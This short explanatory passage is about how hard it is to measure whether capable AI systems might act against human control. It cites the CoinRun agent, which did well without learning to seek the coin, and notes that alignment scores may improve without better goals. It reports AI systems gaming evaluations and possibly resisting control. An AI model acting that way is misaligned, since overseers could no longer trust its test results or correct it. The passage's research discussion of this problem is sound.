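Researchers have not yet agreed on a way to measure whether more capable AI systems might act against human control, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or only its scores. Similarly, an agent in CoinRun could do very well on the training levels without having learned to seek the coin, and the researchers found this out only because they could move the coin and watch. A comparable test is much harder to run on a leading AI model because nobody can safely stage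 some of the situations that matter most. Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited avoids this problem for a while, but the argument weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its own assessment.
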